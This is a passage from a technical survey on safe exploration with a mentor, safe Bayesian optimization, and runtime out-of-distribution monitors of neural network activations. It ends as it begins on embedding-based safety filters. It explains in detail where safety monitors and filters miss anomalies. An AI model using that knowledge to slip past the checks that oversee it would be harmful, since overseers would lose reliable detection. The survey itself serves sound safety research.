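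The later paper *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) defends the assumption with a medical example. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry a similar risk of cancer if they are alike in density, location and so on. But if the risk jumps for any spot over 3 mm, local generalization may fail when the encoding treats size as a single number. The paper answers that a more nuanced encoding would represent the two spots as dissimilar.

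A designer who knows that the danger begins above 3 mm can add a coordinate that is 0 up to 3 mm and 1 above it, which puts a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot at least 1 apart. But the agent was supposed to learn from the mentor where the danger begins. Without that coordinate, the mentor's advice about the 3 mm spot will seem to apply to the 3.1 mm spot, and the agent won't ask.

The 2025 paper states this limit more explicitly than the earlier one. It argues that detecting unfamiliar states is easier than constructing a full encoding, but acknowledges that the algorithm relies on computing distances perfectly. It compares this to requiring a perfect out-of-distribution detector, "which remains a major open problem".

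### Environments with no way back

In the original theory, the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that also have to collect rewards in a Markov decision process where some moves are irreversible and nobody resets the agent after a mistake. Most earlier guarantees assume that an agent can recover from any error. In the paper's example, an agent chooses between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, the agent can't tell which is which, and it gets only one attempt.

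Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same state. Local generalization must also hold for transitions. If the agent copies the mentor's action from a nearby state, the probabilities of the possible next states must change by at most L times the distance between the two states.

The proof then treats a move into worse states as a kind of catastrophe. An algorithm that keeps the total risk small for every payoff function consistent with local generalization also keeps it small for payoffs that represent these moves. The loss in reward is at most T + 1 times that risk. If the risk approaches zero as T grows, the average loss per step does too.

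This is an advance because it covers infinitely many states and needs no prior knowledge of the environment, but it doesn't reduce the dependence on distance. Regret and the number of questions both grow roughly in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which Plaut and colleagues describe as "only barely sublinear" when n is large. After a million steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the average loss per step is 0.1 with two dimensions and 0.53 with ten, on a scale where the maximum reward is 1. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could improve the bounds considerably, since the agent wouldn't have to cover the whole space with questions. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may be reckless too.

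### Tuning a machine without breaking it

In the second body of theory, the "state" is a setting of a machine, such as the gains of a drone's controller. Engineers often have to tune these settings on the real machine, where each trial causes wear and a bad setting may lead to a crash. Bayesian optimization looks for good settings in few trials by building a statistical model of how performance depends on the settings. The safe version starts from at least one setting known to be safe and tries only settings that the model predicts will perform above a minimum.

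The model is usually a Gaussian process, and Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, still describe this as a common approach. A Gaussian process uses a kernel, a function that specifies how strongly the values at two points are related. A standard choice for two settings at distance d is

k = exp(−d²/(2s²))

where s is the length scale, the distance over which the relation fades. Settings one length scale apart have a kernel value of 0.61, and at three length scales it is only 0.01. After some trials, the model gives an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for the performance of every setting x.

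SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, turns these into a cautious estimate, low(x) = μ(x) − β·σ(x), where β sets the degree of caution. It then counts a new setting x′ as safe if some setting x that is already in the safe set satisfies

low(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

Here h is the minimum performance, d is the distance and L is a Lipschitz constant, the most that performance can change per unit of distance. The algorithm tries the safe setting with the most uncertain performance, choosing only among those that could be the best or could show that further settings are safe. A popular variant leaves out L and accepts as safe any setting whose own cautious performance estimate is at least h.

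The length scale determines how far one good result counts as evidence. Suppose a performance below 0 means a crash, and the model initially estimates a performance of 0 with a standard deviation of 1 at every setting. A trial then measures a performance of exactly 1. With β = 2, the variant without L accepts every setting within 0.47 length scales of the tested one. At that distance, the chance of a crash is about 2 per cent.

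If the true length scale is 1 and the engineer enters 4, the algorithm accepts settings up to 1.89 away. At the farthest of these settings, the real chance of a crash is about 43 per cent, but the model's estimate is 2 per cent. A single trial does not reveal the error.

### What goes wrong in practice

The proof that SafeOpt is safe also requires a large enough β. The known formulas for β include the function's norm in the chosen kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Roughly, this norm measures how complicated the function is by the kernel's standard.

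Fiedler, Menn and colleagues write in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that, to their knowledge, every implementation had replaced the formula for β with a rule of thumb, such as setting β to 2. They tested the consequences on 100 artificial functions with a norm of 10, running each algorithm 10,000 times on each function. All the algorithms had the correct kernel and a valid Lipschitz constant. The researchers measured final performance as the share of the possible improvement above the minimum that the algorithm achieved.

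| How SafeOpt set β | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 89% |
| Formula, assumed norm 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 89% |
| Formula, correct norm 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Formula, assumed norm 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 77% |

With a β of 2, fewer than one run in 25 was unsafe overall, but on the worst function it was more than one in four. An engineer has only one machine and can't know beforehand whether it resembles that function, so the overall rate may understate the risk. With the correct norm, no runs were unsafe, but nearly a third never started. Doubling the norm as a precaution raised that share to two-thirds.

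Nobody knows how to find the correct norm for a real machine. Fiedler and colleagues review the many mathematical descriptions of the norm and conclude that engineers can't use any of them to turn ordinary engineering knowledge into a number. Measuring the function in more places generally gives only a lower bound on the norm, but a proof of safety needs an upper bound.

Another test gave the algorithm a theoretically sound β but a kernel with the wrong length scale, four times that of the kernel used to generate the test functions. Safety violations occurred in 12.57 per cent of all runs. The norm measures how complicated a function is relative to a kernel, and a function that is simple at a short length scale can be far more complicated at a longer one. A norm that was correct for the generating kernel is then too small for the algorithm's kernel.

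The exact rate is uncertain. Fiedler and colleagues also report that the worst function had violations in 943 of its 10,000 runs, or 9.43 per cent, which is below the average they report. Every function had the same number of runs, so the worst rate can't be lower than the average, and at least one figure must be wrong. The journal version, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), repeats both. The algorithm's settings allowed violations in up to 1 per cent of runs, and either figure would put the worst function far over that limit.

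A length scale five times too short reduced performance more than the long one did, for both algorithms compared. This is the usual trade-off between misses and false alarms, since a long length scale makes untested settings look familiar and a short one makes them look strange. Using a kernel from a different family made almost no difference when the length scale was right. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that the length scale matters more than the type of kernel, at least in these tests.

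### Relying on a limit to the slope

Their remedy is to remove the kernel from the safety decision. Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO) still uses a Gaussian process to choose promising settings, but it decides which settings are safe by a simpler rule. If a trial at x gives a measured performance y, a new setting x′ is safe when

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

where E is the largest possible measurement error. The proof takes one line. The true performance at x is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L·d(x, x′) on the way to x′. If L and E are correct, no setting that LoSBO tries is ever unsafe, whatever the kernel, length scale or β.

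In the tests, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, almost always got started, and reached 91 per cent of the possible improvement, more than any version of SafeOpt. Engineers could also adjust β during the search to improve performance without affecting safety. However, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the test functions, on a fine grid, and added 10 per cent. Somebody tuning a real machine can't do that, because measuring the slope would require trying settings that may be unsafe.

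Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving the Lipschitz bound L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and say that practitioners must judge the assumption case by case. This is still an improvement on assuming a bound on the RKHS norm, because an engineer can argue about how fast performance might change when a gain goes up by one unit but has no comparable way to argue about the norm.

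L is the most that performance can change per unit of distance, so its value depends on how distance is measured. Suppose a controller has two settings, a gain and a delay. Performance changes by at most 1 per unit of gain and by at most 0.1 per millisecond of delay. A trial measures a performance of 1.0 with an error of at most 0.1, and the minimum allowed is 0, so LoSBO accepts any pair of settings within a distance of 0.9/L of the tested pair. The table shows the correct L for Euclidean distance when delay is measured in each of three units, and how far each setting can then move if the other stays fixed.

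| Unit of delay | Correct L | Permitted change in gain | Permitted change in delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 1.005 | 0.90 | 0.9 ms |
| 10 milliseconds | 1.41 | 0.64 | 6.4 ms |
| 1 second | 100 | 0.009 | 9 ms |

All three rows are safe, but they permit very different searches. The algorithm can explore the gain but barely change the delay when delays are in milliseconds, and the reverse is true when they are in seconds. A better distance for this machine adds the change in gain to a tenth of the change in delay, measured in milliseconds. L is then 1, and the algorithm can use the full range of both settings, 0.90 and 9 ms. LoSBO works with any metric, so a designer can choose this one, but doing so requires knowing how strongly each setting affects performance.

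A mistake in the units is more serious. If an engineer switches the log from milliseconds to seconds and keeps L at 1.005, the rule permits changes in delay of almost 900 ms, about 100 times what is safe. The proof is still valid, but it no longer applies because its assumption about L is false.

LoSBO also isn't guaranteed to find the best setting, and it needs a firm upper limit on measurement error, which a sensor with occasional wild readings doesn't have. It searches a grid of settings, which becomes impractical beyond about three dimensions. Fiedler and colleagues offer a variant without a grid, which they tested in up to ten dimensions.

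### Estimating the norm or accepting some violations

Another response is to keep the kernel and estimate the norm from the trials. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, 2025) generate many random functions that fit the measurements so far, calculate their norms, and take a value near the top of the range as the estimate. They prove that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability and use it on simulated robots and a real inverted pendulum.

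The proof assumes that the norm of the real function behaves like one more random draw from the same source as the norms of the generated functions. An engineer has no direct way to check this, since the real function comes from physics, while a program builds the others from the kernel that the engineer chose.

This algorithm also replaces the Lipschitz constant with a distance computed from the kernel:

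d_k(x, x′)² = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2·k(x, x′)

Performance at two settings can differ by at most the norm of the performance function times the distance the kernel assigns to them, so the kernel is the measure of similarity. With the standard kernel, two settings one true length scale apart have a distance of 0.89. If the engineer enters a length scale four times too long, the distance shrinks to 0.25. A larger estimate of the norm might compensate, because functions from the wrong kernel need larger coefficients to fit measurements that vary quickly. But a search starts with very few measurements, and they may not yet show that variation.

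Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, give up the goal of having no violations. The designer chooses a tolerable share of unsafe trials, and the algorithm stays within it whatever the true function looks like. It uses feedback on its earlier predictions to adjust how cautious it is. The guarantee needs no assumptions about the function because the algorithm starts with a setting known to be safe and can always return to it after using up its allowance of unsafe trials.

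Their kernel has the form exp(−b·d²), where b is the bandwidth parameter. A length scale four times too long corresponds to a b that is 16 times too small. As with Feldman and colleagues' warning system for drones, this error can't push violations above the limit, but it can make the search less efficient.

The guarantee covers the actual share of unsafe trials if safety is measured exactly. If the measurements are noisy, the algorithm is more cautious, and the guarantee holds only with a probability that the designer chooses. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to limit how many of the drug molecules it tests have side effects. The guarantee is much less useful for a machine that can't survive a crash. A limit of 5 per cent over 100 trials permits five crashes, and the first could come before the algorithm has received any feedback.

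## What do monitors of a neural network's internal activity catch and miss?

Plaut and colleagues suggested that an out-of-distribution detector could supply the distances their proof needs. Many of these detectors measure distance inside a neural network trained for another task, such as sorting photographs into classes. The network passes each image through successive layers of neurons, and each neuron turns the numbers it receives into one number, its activation. The last layer has one output per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest output. There is no output for "none of these", so a network trained only on cats and trucks classifies a dog as one or the other.

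To build a monitor, engineers run the training images through the finished network and record the activations in one or more layers. They store these activations or a summary of them, usually separately for each class. The monitor then compares the activations for each new image with the stored ones and raises an alarm if they differ too much.

Engineers mostly record late layers, because two photographs of the same object can differ in almost every pixel but still produce similar activations near the output. However, the network learned those activations to tell its training classes apart, and training did not reward it for registering other differences.

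### Recording which neurons are on

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) described an early monitor, now mainly of historical interest, that reduces every neuron to on or off. The networks used ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so a neuron is on if its activation is above zero. For each class, the monitor stores the on-off pattern of every training image that the network classified correctly. A new image counts as familiar if its pattern differs from at least one stored pattern for the predicted class in at most γ neurons.

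The threshold γ sets the granularity, and a small increase in it makes each stored pattern cover many more patterns. In a layer of 40 neurons, a stored pattern covers only itself when γ is 0, 41 patterns when γ is 1, and 821 when γ is 2.

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on such a layer in a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST. The network misclassified 1.19 per cent of the test images. For each γ, they published the share of images that the monitor flagged and the share of flagged images that the network had misclassified. Multiplying these two shares and dividing by 1.19 per cent gives the share of the network's mistakes that the monitor caught, which is about 69 per cent for a γ of 0 (7.66% × 10.70% / 1.19%).

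| γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were misclassified | Misclassified images caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% |

The network gets 119 of 10,000 images wrong. With a γ of 0, the monitor catches 82 of these mistakes and raises 684 false alarms. With a γ of 2, it raises 41 false alarms but catches only 19 mistakes.

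Cheng and colleagues recommend increasing γ until the network is fairly likely to be wrong when the monitor raises an alarm. They describe the monitor at γ = 2 as "largely silent", but consider its rare alarms worth heeding. Their rule for choosing γ makes alarms more reliable but takes no account of the mistakes the monitor misses. If a car's safety depended on the monitor, a designer might reasonably prefer the setting with 684 false alarms.

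They also argue that the monitor is easier to certify than a statistical detector because its alarms are always genuine. An alarm is genuine only in the sense that it proves no correctly classified training image of the predicted class had a pattern within γ of the new one. It doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

Reducing neurons to on or off also discards how active each one is, so the monitor can't distinguish an activation of 0.01 from one of 5, though it does distinguish 0 from 0.01. For a second network, which reads traffic signs, Cheng and colleagues monitored only a quarter of the 84 neurons in a layer. They chose the neurons that most affected the network's output for a stop sign, so the monitor would miss an anomaly that appeared only in the other neurons.

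### Boxes around the training data

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, kept the activations as numbers. For each neuron, their monitor stores the lowest and highest activation among a class's training images. These limits form a box with one dimension per neuron, and a new image is outside the box if any of its activations falls outside that neuron's limits. The method is also faster than using on-off patterns. When they tried those on a layer of 84 neurons, their computer ran out of memory.

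A single box can contain a lot of empty space. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the training images of one class form two clusters. In one cluster both activations are between 0 and 1, and in the other both are between 9 and 10. A single box around both clusters must span 0 to 10 for each neuron, so it accepts an image at (5, 5), which is far from both. Henzinger and colleagues therefore divide each class into clusters with k-means and draw a box around each cluster. The monitor accepts an image if it lies in any of the boxes for the predicted class.

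They keep adding clusters until one more would reduce the total squared distance by less than a fraction τ. A smaller τ generally means more clusters and smaller boxes. For activations spread evenly along a line, a τ of 0.07 would produce 28 clusters and a τ of 0.3 would produce six. They used 0.07 for three collections of images and 0.3 for traffic signs, which had too few training images per class to fill small boxes. They also enlarged the traffic-sign boxes by 10 per cent to reduce false alarms.

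Boxes avoid the problem with units in the example of the robot near the edge. Doubling all of one neuron's readings also doubles its limits, so the same images stay inside the box. The clustering step brings the problem back, because k-means uses Euclidean distance and may group the images differently after the doubling.

Henzinger and colleagues also tried balls, but these were too coarse because they have the same radius in every direction, while neurons vary over different ranges. Shapes with diagonal sides fitted more tightly, but plain boxes in four layers caught more new classes with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds to run instead of 121. The monitor accepted an image only if the neurons' values fell inside a box in all four layers. Monitoring more layers was therefore more useful than describing one layer more exactly.

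These tests were fair because the researchers trained each network on some of the classes in a collection and used the rest as unknown inputs, much like deleting all the doorway records from the corridor robot's log. But they used one τ for all classes and layers within a collection and didn't study how τ affected the results.

In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) built monitors for the ten digits with 12 values of τ, from 1 down to 0.01, where lower values give smaller boxes. They tested the monitors on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. Most of the boxes were too coarse and let many of the unfamiliar inputs through. Smaller boxes caught more, but false alarms began to change only when τ was very low, in most cases below 0.1. Changing τ had no effect on the monitors for 3, 5, 6 and 9.

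A rough calculation suggests why τ had to be so low. The monitors in this test tracked the network's ten outputs. If a class filled a ten-dimensional box evenly, cutting the box in half would reduce the total squared distance by only 7.5 per cent, because the cut shortens one of the ten sides. Any τ above 0.075 would then leave a single box. A threshold that splits points along a line into dozens of clusters can therefore fail to split the data from a layer with many neurons.

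Wu and colleagues found that choosing τ separately for each digit always gave a better balance of misses and false alarms than using one value for all digits. They also stored boxes for images that the network had misclassified. If a new image falls in both kinds of box, the monitor reports uncertainty. A designer can infer from this that either the boxes are too large or the network doesn't separate its mistakes from its correct answers.

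### Near and far anomalies

Researchers usually test detectors on two types of anomaly. Near-OOD images resemble the training images but show kinds of object that the training set lacks, while far-OOD images look very different. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the standard near-OOD sets are two other collections of everyday photographs. The far-OOD sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes of places.

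The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random anomalous image higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50 per cent and a perfect detector 100. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it measures how well the distances rank the images without specifying the granularity, meaning how large a distance counts as anomalous.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) extends the box monitor. The basic version counts how many readings fall outside each of the predicted class's boxes and uses the lowest count as the score. The paper also adds readings from convolutional layers, which slide small pattern detectors across the image. For each detector, the monitor records the strongest and weakest responses and the share of positions where the response was positive.

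They then varied how many of these layers the monitor used, always including the penultimate layer, just before the output. The table gives the AUROC for a network trained on CIFAR-100.

| Layers monitored | Far anomalies | Near anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Penultimate only | 83.5% | 79.6% |
| Plus the last convolutional layer | 84.7% | 77.7% |
| Plus the last two | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| Plus the last three | 90.0% | 77.1% |
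| Plus the last four | 89.9% | 76.2% |

Reading three more layers makes the monitor clearly better at detecting very different images and somewhat worse at detecting similar ones. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that earlier layers respond to edges, colours and textures. Handwritten digits differ from photographs in all three, but photographs of different animals have similar textures, so for them the extra readings mostly add noise.

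The better version depends on which anomalies matter. If a car's camera is most likely to fail because of mud on the lens, the extra layers would probably help. If the main concern is a type of vehicle absent from the training data, they may make detection worse. A designer who looked only at the average of the two columns would choose three extra layers without noticing this trade-off.

This trade-off doesn't always occur. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, adding layers raised the far score from 92.5 to about 95.5 per cent, while the near score stayed between 90 and 91 per cent.

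This method groups the training images by one set of readings and draws the boxes with another. Changing the readings used for grouping moved the CIFAR-100 scores by less than 1.5 points, but changing those used for the boxes had a much larger effect. The near score was 72.1 per cent when the boxes used only the share of positive responses, compared with 79.6 per cent when they used only the penultimate layer.

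The number of clusters also made almost no difference under single linkage, which tends to produce long, thin groups. Dividing these further hardly reduces the total space inside the boxes. Complete linkage was sensitive to the number of clusters and gave the best results on far anomalies, so insensitivity to this setting isn't a sign of quality. More clusters helped on CIFAR-10 but slightly hurt results on near anomalies for CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has fewer images per class, and the limits of a box drawn around a handful of images are unreliable.

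### Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours

A monitor can measure how far an image's activations are from those of the training data instead of drawing boxes. The nearest-neighbour monitor uses the distance to the k-th nearest training image. It can follow groups of any shape, but it has to store the training images' activations and search them for every new image.

The Mahalanobis method stores only the average activations of each class and a covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much the activations vary around those averages and how they vary together. If z is the list of activations for a new image and μ is a class average, the squared distance is

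D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The monitor uses the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. If the activations vary independently, this distance divides each neuron's deviation by its standard deviation, or typical spread, before squaring and adding. Suppose one neuron has a standard deviation of 10 and another 0.1, and a new image deviates from the average by 5 on the first and by 1 on the second. The Euclidean distance is 5.1 and comes almost entirely from the first neuron, while the Mahalanobis distance is 10.01 and comes almost entirely from the second, because a deviation of 1 is ten times that neuron's typical spread.

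Changing a neuron's units doesn't change this distance, since the standard deviation changes with them. But as with the rescaled wine measurements, the weights come from the data, so a harmless change in a neuron that was nearly constant during training can count for more than a serious change in one that varied a lot.

Which of the two methods works better depends on the network. Yahiaoui and colleagues list results for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, which has the newer transformer design. Both networks sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and both are tested on the same anomalies.

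| Network | Anomalies | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Far | 74.3% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Near | 55.4% | 71.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Far | 92.6% | 90.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | Near | 79.0% | 74.1% |

Mahalanobis distance is barely better than guessing on near anomalies with ResNet-50, but with ViT-B/16 it beats nearest neighbours on both near and far anomalies. A team that replaced one network with the other and kept its old distance function could therefore end up using the worse of the two measures, even though the photographs and the dangers hadn't changed.

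The choice of similarity measure can matter even more in robotics. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that films gauges in offices and industrial sites. They trained one world model on videos of successful inspections and another on known failures, such as a gauge hidden behind equipment. Both models use the current frame's latent to predict the next frame's latent. A video counts as anomalous if its score exceeds both models' thresholds.

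The researchers used scores that included two distances from the average latent and the error in the model's prediction of the next latent. They set a threshold for each score so that a chosen share of ordinary calibration videos fell below it, then tested 53 anomalous videos with problems such as glare, shadows or blur.

| Calibration videos below the threshold | Anomalies caught by Mahalanobis distance | By Euclidean distance | By prediction error |
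|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 54.7% | 90.6% |
| 95% | 100% | 37.7% | 77.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The latents were the same, so changing the distance function alone raised the detection rate in the last row from zero to 100 per cent. But Ho and colleagues don't recommend Mahalanobis distance. They report that it was prone to overfitting the calibration videos and could classify valid successes as anomalies just because they looked different.

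The distance formula is known to be unreliable when the representation is long and examples are few. There were 45 successful and 37 failed calibration videos, and each latent contains hundreds of numbers or more. The latents will hardly have varied in some directions, so the formula gives those directions enormous weight, and almost any new video will seem far away. A detector that flags everything new will catch every anomaly, but it will also flag ordinary videos. When Ho and colleagues stabilised the calculation, the difference between ordinary and anomalous videos disappeared.

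It is unclear from the published false-alarm figures how serious the problem was. At the lowest threshold, Mahalanobis distance reportedly classified exactly 90 per cent of the 45 successful test videos correctly, but that would be 40.5 videos, which isn't a whole number. Ho and colleagues consider prediction error more reliable. At the lowest threshold, it classified about 91 per cent of the successes, known failures and anomalies correctly.

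### When the network has not learned the difference

All these methods assume that an unfamiliar image produces unfamiliar activations. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this assumption is the basic mistake. The detectors measure whether an image's activations are far from those of the training images, but the designer wants to know whether the image comes from a different source, and an image can meet one condition without the other.

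In one simple example, a network is trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it does with 95 per cent accuracy. Pictures of dogs produce activations that overlap almost completely with those produced by cats. Fur and four legs are enough to distinguish a cat from a truck, so training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. Mahalanobis distance detects the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

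To estimate how often this happens, Li and colleagues ran an oracle test on four networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of anomalous images. For each combination of network and image set, they trained a simple classifier, the oracle, on the activations of both normal and anomalous images, then tested it on images it hadn't seen. A real detector should do worse than the oracle because it never gets examples of the anomalies it will meet. They conclude that if even the oracle confuses two images, the activations lack the information needed to separate them.

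The oracle made mistakes on the harder sets. Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because their oracle was a linear classifier. It could separate the images only with a flat boundary, and a more flexible classifier might have done better. The test is still a useful check on any proposed monitor, because if the oracle fails, adjusting the threshold won't help much.

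The oracle also did much better than the real detectors, so the activations often contained useful information that the distance function did not use. A network's penultimate layer has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and only a few of them may separate normal images from a particular kind of anomaly, while the rest add noise to the distance.

Anomalies can be much harder to detect when a distance includes directions in which they don't differ from normal images. Suppose the activations vary independently in 100 directions with a standard deviation of 1, and anomalies differ from normal images only by a shift of 3 in one direction. A distance that uses only that direction has an AUROC of about 0.97. The Mahalanobis distance over all 100 has an AUROC of about 0.67, because random variation in the other 99 directions makes the shift hard to detect.

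Li and colleagues found the same effect in real networks. They applied principal component analysis to normal and anomalous images together, then computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the main directions, choosing whichever number between 32 and 256 worked best. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two transformers, irrelevant directions accounted for nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

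But finding those directions required examples of the anomalies, and the directions that revealed one kind didn't reveal others. For one transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of things outside the 1,000 classes, improved detection of those photographs but made detection of textures and of unfamiliar plants and animals considerably worse. As the ugly duckling theorem implies, a distance has to favour some differences over others, and here the right ones to favour depend on an anomaly that nobody has seen yet.

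Describing the training data more accurately doesn't always improve detection. Li and colleagues took the covariance matrix for ResNet-50's activations and gradually replaced it with one that treats all directions alike, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into the Euclidean distance from the class average. Each step made the description fit normal images less well but improved detection of ImageNet-OOD images. On Ho and colleagues' robot, however, Mahalanobis distance caught far more anomalies than Euclidean distance.

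The choice of how finely to group data causes similar difficulties. Li and colleagues imagine a data set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A detector that models how common each breed is will rate a typical dog as about 100 times more anomalous than a typical cat, because the dogs are divided among more breeds. A detector meant to find other animals should treat all dogs as one group, but that purpose can't be inferred from the data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the right level of detail may be hard to specify even after someone has decided what should count as an anomaly.

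### Do confidence scores, larger networks or known anomalies help?

A monitor can use the network's confidence in its answer instead of a distance. Li and colleagues tested this with 14 networks and three sets of anomalies, setting the threshold so that 95 per cent of normal images passed. On average, about two-thirds of the anomalous images passed too. Confidence measures how strongly the network favours one known class over the others. It can reasonably be low for a normal photograph that contains several objects, while striped textures often produced high confidence.

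Networks improve only slowly as they get larger and train on more data. Even for the largest network in the study, which was trained on images from across the internet, Li and colleagues attribute an error of more than 5 per cent on ImageNet-OOD to missing information.

Showing a network some anomalies during training helps it recognise later anomalies if they are similar to the ones it was shown. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for everything else, and used cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "everything else". The network then correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The examples were another collection of recorded dangers, and as with other such collections, it was uncertain how much a new danger could differ from each example and still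 be recognised.

This kind of training can also make the network worse at its main task. In a related method called outlier exposure, the network is trained to make low-confidence predictions on a large set of anomalous images. When Li and colleagues applied it to a network trained on CIFAR-10, detection of most new kinds of image improved. But the network's accuracy fell by more than 10 per cent on altered versions of familiar images, such as blurred ones, which it should still have recognised. A robot that has to work in fog needs to recognise pedestrians in it, and flagging the image as unusual is not enough.

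### Can the network's geometry show which detector to use?

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, are more optimistic. They agree that no detector is best everywhere, but argue that the arrangement of a network's activations predicts which detectors will work best for it. If so, a designer could choose a distance function without any examples of anomalies.

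One study compared 22 scoring rules on convolutional networks and transformers trained on four collections of photographs. In the convolutional networks, scores based on the network's outputs did well on anomalies that resembled the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the activations became more competitive as the anomalies differed more from that data. In the transformers, the leading methods mostly measured how much of an image's activations lay outside the main directions of the training data.

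Eight measurements of neural collapse describe the geometry. Neural collapse is the tendency, late in training, for each class's activations to gather tightly around their average while the averages spread out evenly. It could plausibly affect the choice of detector, since the distance to a class average is more informative when the class stays close to it. Across the four training settings, differences in geometry correlated with differences in the ranking of detectors, with coefficients between 0.37 and 0.70.

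They then trained a simple model to shortlist promising detectors using the eight measurements. They fitted it on one family of convolutional networks, VGG-13, and tested it on another, ResNet-18. The shortlists had about eight of the 22 detectors each. The next table shows how far the best detector on each shortlist fell short of the best of all 22, on an error scale where 0 is ideal.

| Anomalies | Best single detector for all networks | Random shortlist of the same size | Predicted shortlist |
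|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| Intermediate | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

The predicted shortlist reduced the shortfall by 55 to 80 per cent compared with always using the same detector. But this overstates the method's benefit, because it counts only the best of the eight detectors on the shortlist, and a designer without examples of anomalies wouldn't know which one that was. Even a random shortlist beat the single detector, because it had eight chances to include a better one. Compared with random shortlists, the predicted shortlist reduced the shortfall by about 36 per cent for near and intermediate anomalies and 65 per cent for far ones.

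That is still a real gain, but it didn't hold for all the networks tested. On 47 ImageNet networks and on transformers that had been pretrained and then adapted, random shortlists of detectors did about as well as those predicted from the measurements. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that, in their data, the measurements select detectors well only between closely related convolutional networks.

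Another of their findings weakens Li and colleagues' case. They projected activations onto the main directions of the normal training data, without using any anomalies. On convolutional networks, this improved Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons. Some irrelevant directions can therefore be removed in advance, although Mahalanobis distance still didn't perform as well as the leading detectors.

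Whether an anomaly counts as "near" or "far" also depends on the similarity measure. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier grouped sets of anomalies by applying k-means to distances computed with CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, this method classed house numbers as intermediate, whereas the benchmark that Yahiaoui and colleagues used classes them as far. The number of groups affected which detectors ranked best. For transformers trained on CIFAR-100, eight detectors tied for best on far anomalies when there were two groups. With three groups, one detector led on intermediate anomalies and two others led on far ones.

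The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measure how close a detector comes to the best one available, while Li and colleagues ask how good the best one can be. A shortlist can include the best of 22 detectors even if that detector misses most of the anomalies. The network that learned only aeroplanes, cats and trucks calculates its outputs from the same activations that make dogs look like cats, so replacing a distance with a confidence score would not recover the missing information.

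## How does the choice of text embedding affect safety filters and agent memory?

Language-model systems also use neural networks to measure distances, but between texts instead of images. An encoder is a network that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts about similar things usually get similar embeddings. A filter can score a prompt or a response by comparing its embedding with those of examples that people have labelled safe or harmful. An agent can also compare embeddings to find records in its memory that resemble its current task.

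The usual measure is cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v, it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

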